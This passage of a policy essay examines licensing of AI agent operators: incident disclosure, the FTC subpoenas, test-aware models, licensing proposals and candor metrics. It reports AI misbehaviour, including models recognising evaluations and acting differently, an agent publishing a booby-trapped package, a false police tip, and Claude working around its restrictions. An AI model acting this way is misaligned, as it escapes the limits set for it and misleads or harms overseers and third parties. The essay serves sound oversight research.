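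This also limits how far anyone can trust the favorable comparison. Independent records eventually showed what Cruise had left out, but nearly everything known about Anthropic's cases comes from Anthropic. A company that disclosed its minor incidents and hid a serious one would look the same from outside. Anthropic planned an independent review of the July incidents by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with access to all the transcripts. That would be a better check than anything the reporting laws provide, apart from the audits Illinois will require in 2028.

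Anthropic was both developer and operator in its own tests, so it had every transcript. When a business deploys an agent built on another company's model, the business may keep only partial records, and the developer may not see what the agent did with the business's systems. Perhaps neither would know enough to write a report like Anthropic's.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes closest to a regulator that is questioning AI companies. It began investigating them in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that by the time the investigation became public, the companies were under scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic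 and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The FTC sent the demands on October 14, five days after Anthropic's report on the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarizes an unnamed source's description of them. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively," according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

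The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's powers. The agency can't decide whether an agent is safe enough to deploy, but it can act if a company overstated its product's safety to customers. California's DMV took a similar approach to Tesla's advertising, but the FTC could get much more information because it is asking for the incident records directly. However, the companies will be answering after the fact, and the public may never see their answers.

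The inquiry could also discourage disclosure, since a company that publishes its incidents gives investigators a list to work from. Anthropic still published its October report nine days after the inquiry became public, and promised to report new cases as its review continued.

### Models that recognize tests

If disclosures are hard to check, a government might prefer to test agents itself, as British officials do with self-driving cars. Tests are useful for finding out what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do in use, because models often detect that someone is testing them.

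AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A model's good behavior in such a test may show only how it acts when it believes someone is watching. A model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which the company programmed to cheat on emissions tests.

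A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior, so Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition affects what the model does. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal state and score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to the system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each model. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how, or how much, the model's behavior changed. The objection is fair, because a regulator would need to know whether the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

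Anthropic has sometimes thrown out its own results for this reason. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted in 2025, covers staged scenarios of extreme misconduct, including attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it recognized them as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations and did not publish them in full. Haiku 4.5 later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A scenario about murder would not have revealed that the model would fill in a police form when its instructions failed to forbid it. Nothing suggests that it sent the tip because it had stopped suspecting a test.

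Models also mistake real situations for tests. During the July incidents, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its booby-trapped package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A model that suspects a test everywhere could be more reckless than usual outside tests, even if it is more careful than usual during them.

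A regulator would therefore want records of what agents do in actual use. Developers collect these with monitors, usually other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI found in its pre-release testing that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Anthropic admitted in August that it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring, especially those run by outside partners, and had mostly checked only a sample of transcripts afterward.

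Monitoring adds a step that matters much less for cars:

share of incidents reported = share the developer detects × share of those it discloses

If two developers have the same number of incidents, one that detects a quarter of them and discloses all it detects will report as many as one that detects them all and hides three quarters. Candor affects only the share of detected incidents that a developer discloses. To tell the two developers apart, a regulator would have to know how thoroughly each one searches. Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,006 runs, but in October it did not say how many it had reviewed.

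## What a license for AI agent operators could require

A license could require an operator to keep records of what its agents do, search those records for failures and report what it finds. Current rules require little of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scored six regulatory regimes from 0 to 3 on how directly they cover each of eight layers of an AI system. The regimes averaged 2.3 for source data and for the model, but they covered an agent's actions only through general duties on the deploying company and a requirement for a stop button.

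Proposals to do more differ mainly in whether the government would approve the developer, the agent, or the company that deploys the agent.

### Regulating the developer

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, make developers register and report, and consider requiring licenses. Few companies had agents to deploy at the time, and the paper was mostly about what a powerful model could do, whoever used it.

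In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because developers can now greatly improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer. They leave open which duties a covered company would face. These could range from disclosure to inspections and operating licenses like those for a nuclear plant.

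They argue that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, a developer could escape it by not looking for those properties. A law triggered by spending removes that reason to stay ignorant. A covered developer might then have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had tested for them.

But a $1 billion threshold would miss nearly every company that runs agents on someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could also miss dangerous systems behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer for those.

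### Certifying and registering agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates that cap how independently an agent may act. It defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs all the work and the agent helps on request. At level 4 the user only approves important actions and clears obstacles, and at level 5 the user can watch the agent or switch it off but can't steer it. A developer would give an outside body the agent and an "autonomy case," evidence that the agent stays at or below its level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent got new tools or worked in a new environment.

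This would avoid holding every agent to the same standard, which, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), creates either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. But it relies on tests, and models often recognize when they are being tested. Approval can also become a formality. A shop owner who approves a hundred payments a month will probably stop reading them, and an agent certified at level 4 will then operate at close to level 5.

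Registration would require less than a license. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that developers register their most advanced models without meeting any safety standard. They would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested each model and what risks they know of, and would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. Candor would in effect be the only condition of entry. A separate register would link each agent to a person or company that others can sue. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that it was registered, so a government could shut the agent out of the market by revoking its registration.

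*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for two tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, and the full tier adds a surety bond, a financial guarantee that could pay people the agent harms. Estonia has drafted a simpler scheme, in which a code would show whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported warnings from experts that the scheme could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. The government has narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each. An identifier helps a victim find the responsible party, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails or whether anyone reports the failures.

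### Financial licenses in Britain and plans in Washington

Britain is already applying an existing operator license to some agents. On November 24, 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Some agents will need FCA authorization at launch, and others may need it later as they change. Activities that may require authorization include payment services, credit broking and financial advice (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider (Stan, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, 2026), and a regulated firm stays responsible for AI that it buys from someone else.

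Candor is already a problem in Britain. In an open letter to firms launching personal agents, the FCA and three other regulators wrote that some companies had approached them early, but that engagement had not been "consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

American plans are less developed. *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that the senator was preparing legislation, and *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that the administration was exploring an AI safety regulator. An article in Lawfare describes another option under consideration, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. Companies could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics expect such a body to serve the industry or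 to stifle it, and it would mostly cover developers rather than agent operators.

### The case against licensing

The best argument against licensing operators comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of a Texas bill, HB 1709. The bill would have made many companies that use AI write risk plans and impact assessments for decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. A license for everyone who operates an agent would likewise be too broad. It would cover millions of harmless uses, and most operators could do little about a dangerous tendency that the model acquired in training.

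The cost would also favor large companies. If audits and compliance staff cost $120,000 a year, they would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $1.2 million and 0.1% at one that earns $120 million. A law that covers only the biggest developers avoids this problem, but an operator license can't, because many operators are small.

A strict American license could push operators toward open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from developers who answer to no American regulator. Chinese labs are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. More than 270 organizations have signed a letter against premature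 limits on open weights, arguing that these models widen access and give users more control, EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* reports. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) raises the legal difficulty that model weights might count as speech.

These objections are strong against a general license but weaker against one for companies that run agents on other people's behalf in activities where a mistake can harm someone's finances, health or legal rights. Such a license would regulate the act of making a payment but not the publication of model weights. It could also work with open-weight models, because a bank can refuse an unlicensed operator whatever model it uses. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, similarly considers it broadly feasible to regulate how companies apply AI, but thinks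 rules on developing frontier models are much harder to enforce because governments can't easily verify compliance. The license would not replace fraud law or bank security, because criminals would ignore it.

A license also gives officials power that they could abuse, but they may already have such power without one. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A license with written criteria and a right of appeal would be an improvement. Companies' own promises have not held up well either. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

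### Where the robotaxi comparison breaks down

A hypothetical company charges 2,000 small businesses $50 a month each for an agent that pays their invoices. The agent makes 200,000 payments a month and runs on a model another company developed. The robotaxi permit is a useful starting point for regulating this service, but several parts need to change.

Waymo both develops its software and runs its fleet, so it is clear which company should report a crash. In the payment service, the developer trains the model, the payment company gives the agent its tools and limits, and the small business decides whom it owes. The payment company is the best candidate for the license because it chooses what the agent may do, and its customers depend on it to get that right. But it can't explain a fault in a model it didn't train, so the license could require it to have a contract that obliges the developer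 to give notice of important model changes and help investigate failures. Britain's separate duties for self-driving entities and operators are a better precedent here than California's permits.

Defining what an agent may do is also harder than defining where a car may drive. The DMV can permit a car on city streets and exclude it from freeways. The equivalent for an agent is a set of permissions. The FCA published the Mills Review in July 2026, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the review calls for "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority." *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "permission envelope" that specifies spending limits, permitted types of asset, borrowing restrictions, whether the agent may delegate, and when its authority expires.

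These limits are easier to enforce than a freeway ban, because a bank can decline any payment above $10,000, whereas no barrier stops a robotaxi from entering a freeway. But a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is much weaker, as Anthropic found when Claude worked around its restrictions. A license should therefore count a limit only if something outside the agent enforces it.

Bad payments can look like correct ones, which makes them harder to recognize than most crashes. For this service, a reportable incident could be any payment that goes to the wrong recipient, duplicates another, or exceeds the agent's authority, even if the operator recovered the money. The regulator could also collect the number of payments that banks blocked, much as California now collects hard-braking events. Reporting every typing error individually would make the serious cases hard to find, so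 the operator could report minor errors as quarterly totals.

The last difference is that many businesses may depend on one model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check who was a foreign national, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's less powerful models had remained available, as Fortune (2026) reported, so customers could use those instead.

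Anthropic objected that one narrow potential jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. The disruption from a recall also weakens the regulator's position, because if the only available penalty would cut off thousands of blameless businesses, a company may reasonably doubt that the regulator will use it.

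Licensing the operator partly solves this, because a regulator could suspend one payment company without touching the model that others use. It could also limit the suspension to one function, such as paying new recipients. The DMV let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers, and a payment company could keep running if the small businesses approved every payment. Hadfield's off-switch would be safer if the license required the operator to test that fallback in advance.

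### Three licenses for the payment agent

Suppose the payment agent starts accepting forged invoices with new bank details after the developer updates the model. It sends a fraudster 40 payments averaging $5,000 before the operator notices. The operator also has 30 ordinary errors among its 600,000 payments that quarter.

A performance-only license would limit harmful errors to, say, 100 per million payments. Under an operator-only license, the regulator would judge the company, but in this comparison it never refuses a candid company over its error rate. The last design requires both honest conduct and acceptable results.

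| What happens | Performance only | Operator only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reports the 40 payments within a day | It reports 117 errors per million and loses its license for three months | It keeps its license | It keeps its license, but the small businesses must approve payments to new bank accounts until it shows that its fix works |
| The operator hides the 40 payments | It reports 50 errors per million and keeps its license | It keeps its license unless someone finds out, and then loses it | It keeps its license unless someone finds out, and then loses it |
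| A candid operator has 90 errors every quarter | It reports 150 errors per million and loses its license | It keeps its license while its customers keep losing money | The small businesses must approve every payment until the rate falls below the limit |

The performance-only license gives the wrong result in the forged-invoices case because the honest company loses its license while the dishonest one keeps it. The operator-only license avoids that but doesn't protect the customers of a company that is honest and bad at its job. Requiring both handles all three cases, but only if the regulator responds to a reported failure with a narrow restriction. If the regulator suspended the whole service, the honest company would be no better off than under the performance-only license.

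The operator's incentives depend on the concealment threshold, D/(D + S), where D is the cost of disclosing a failure and S is the extra penalty for hiding it. This example assumes the operator refunds its customers $200,000 when it discloses, a three-month suspension costs it $300,000 in revenue, the narrow restriction costs it $50,000, and permanently losing its license would cost it $2 million.

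| License | D | S | Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | $500,000 | $0 | 100 percent |
| Operator only | $200,000 | $2 million | 9 percent |
| Both required | $250,000 | $2 million | 11 percent |

In practice, other laws would punish a false report, so S would rarely be zero, and comparing the other two is more useful. Requiring acceptable results makes concealment slightly more tempting, because disclosure can then lead to a restriction. That seems a small drawback, given that the requirement lets the regulator act against an honest but careless company. If the regulator used a three-month suspension instead of the narrow restriction, the threshold would rise to 20 percent.

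Requiring both is also the most expensive design, because the regulator has to measure errors and judge conduct. For a company with $1.2 million in revenue, the regulator might do better to start with a low payment limit and a light review, then ask for more evidence as the service grows.

### Raising the chance of discovery

None of these licenses can reveal a hidden failure by itself. A street crash has witnesses, but an agent's actions may be visible only in its operator's logs. Payment errors are easier to detect than most failures, since an unpaid supplier will complain. But each small business sees only its own loss and may blame a careless bookkeeper, so only the operator can easily see that 40 customers lost money in the same way.

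Random audits would not help much. An auditor who checked 1,000 of the quarter's payments would have about a 6 percent chance of finding even one of the 40, which is below both the 9 and 11 percent thresholds. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to check about 43,000. A computer could check that many, but it might not recognize a well-forged invoice.

Reports from the victims would be far more effective. If each of the 40 had a 1 percent chance of complaining to the regulator, the chance of at least one complaint would be 33 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be 87 percent. The license could encourage complaints by requiring every payment record to identify the agent and its operator and to explain how to complain directly to the regulator. Some of California's traffic notices, by contrast, go through the company.

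A complaint leads to discovery only if the regulator can then find the other 39 payments. The operator would have to keep its logs for a fixed period, perhaps several years, and store a copy with someone who can't alter it at the operator's request. For payments, the bank's records are an independent check. If the bank processed 600,000 payments and the operator's logs show 594,000, the regulator should ask about the missing 6,000. Agents that mostly browse websites or write code don't leave a second record like this, so a license for them would have to rely more on auditors and employees.

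Employees may be the best witnesses to deliberate concealment. A license could require a protected way for them to take questions to the regulator. Someone like the Cruise employee who asked at work about the omitted second movement could then ask the regulator instead. Outside researchers can also help. After the government lifted its June order, Anthropic announced a program for them to submit potential jailbreaks, according to GovConWire.

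### Measuring candor

A regulator that licenses operators partly on their honesty could track three measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How an operator could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report | Hours between detecting an incident and reporting it | Search less, so that it detects incidents later, or file an empty notice at once | Also count from the incident itself, and stop the clock only when the report contains the main facts |
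| Completeness against logs | Share of the incidents that auditors or outsiders find in the logs that the operator had already reported | Fail to log some actions, or report many trivial incidents and omit a serious one | Compare the logs with bank records, and score serious incidents separately |
| Corrections volunteered | Share of the important errors in its reports that the operator corrected before anyone pointed them out | Plant harmless errors and correct them later | Count only errors that could have changed a regulator's decision |

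Measuring the time to a report from both the incident and its discovery would separate slow detection from slow reporting. Slow detection probably caused most of the delay over Claude's false police tip. An operator with a similar record needs better monitoring more than a penalty for dishonesty.

The share of corrections that a company makes without outside pressure is more informative than the number of corrections, because a company that gets its reports right the first time has nothing to correct. Cruise, which corrected its written reports to NHTSA only under pressure from GM, would have scored badly. The measure should also cover statements that become false later, as Boeing's description of its flight control software did.

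All three measures are unreliable for an operator with few incidents. If auditors find four incidents and the operator had reported three of them, its score is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 percent. A regulator shouldn't revoke a license on that evidence. It could use the score to decide whom to audit next, and revoke a license only when it has proved that the operator knew of a serious failure and didn't report it.

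A company that reports no incidents is the hardest to judge, because it may be excellent or may not be looking for them. The regulator could test this by creating some incidents itself. With the banks' cooperation, it could send the agent forged invoices from accounts it controls and return any money the agent pays. If the agent pays 20 of them and the operator reports 15, the operator is detecting and disclosing about 75 percent of that kind of failure. The operator could game this test only by learning which invoices are fake, and if it can do that reliably, it should be stopping the payments anyway.
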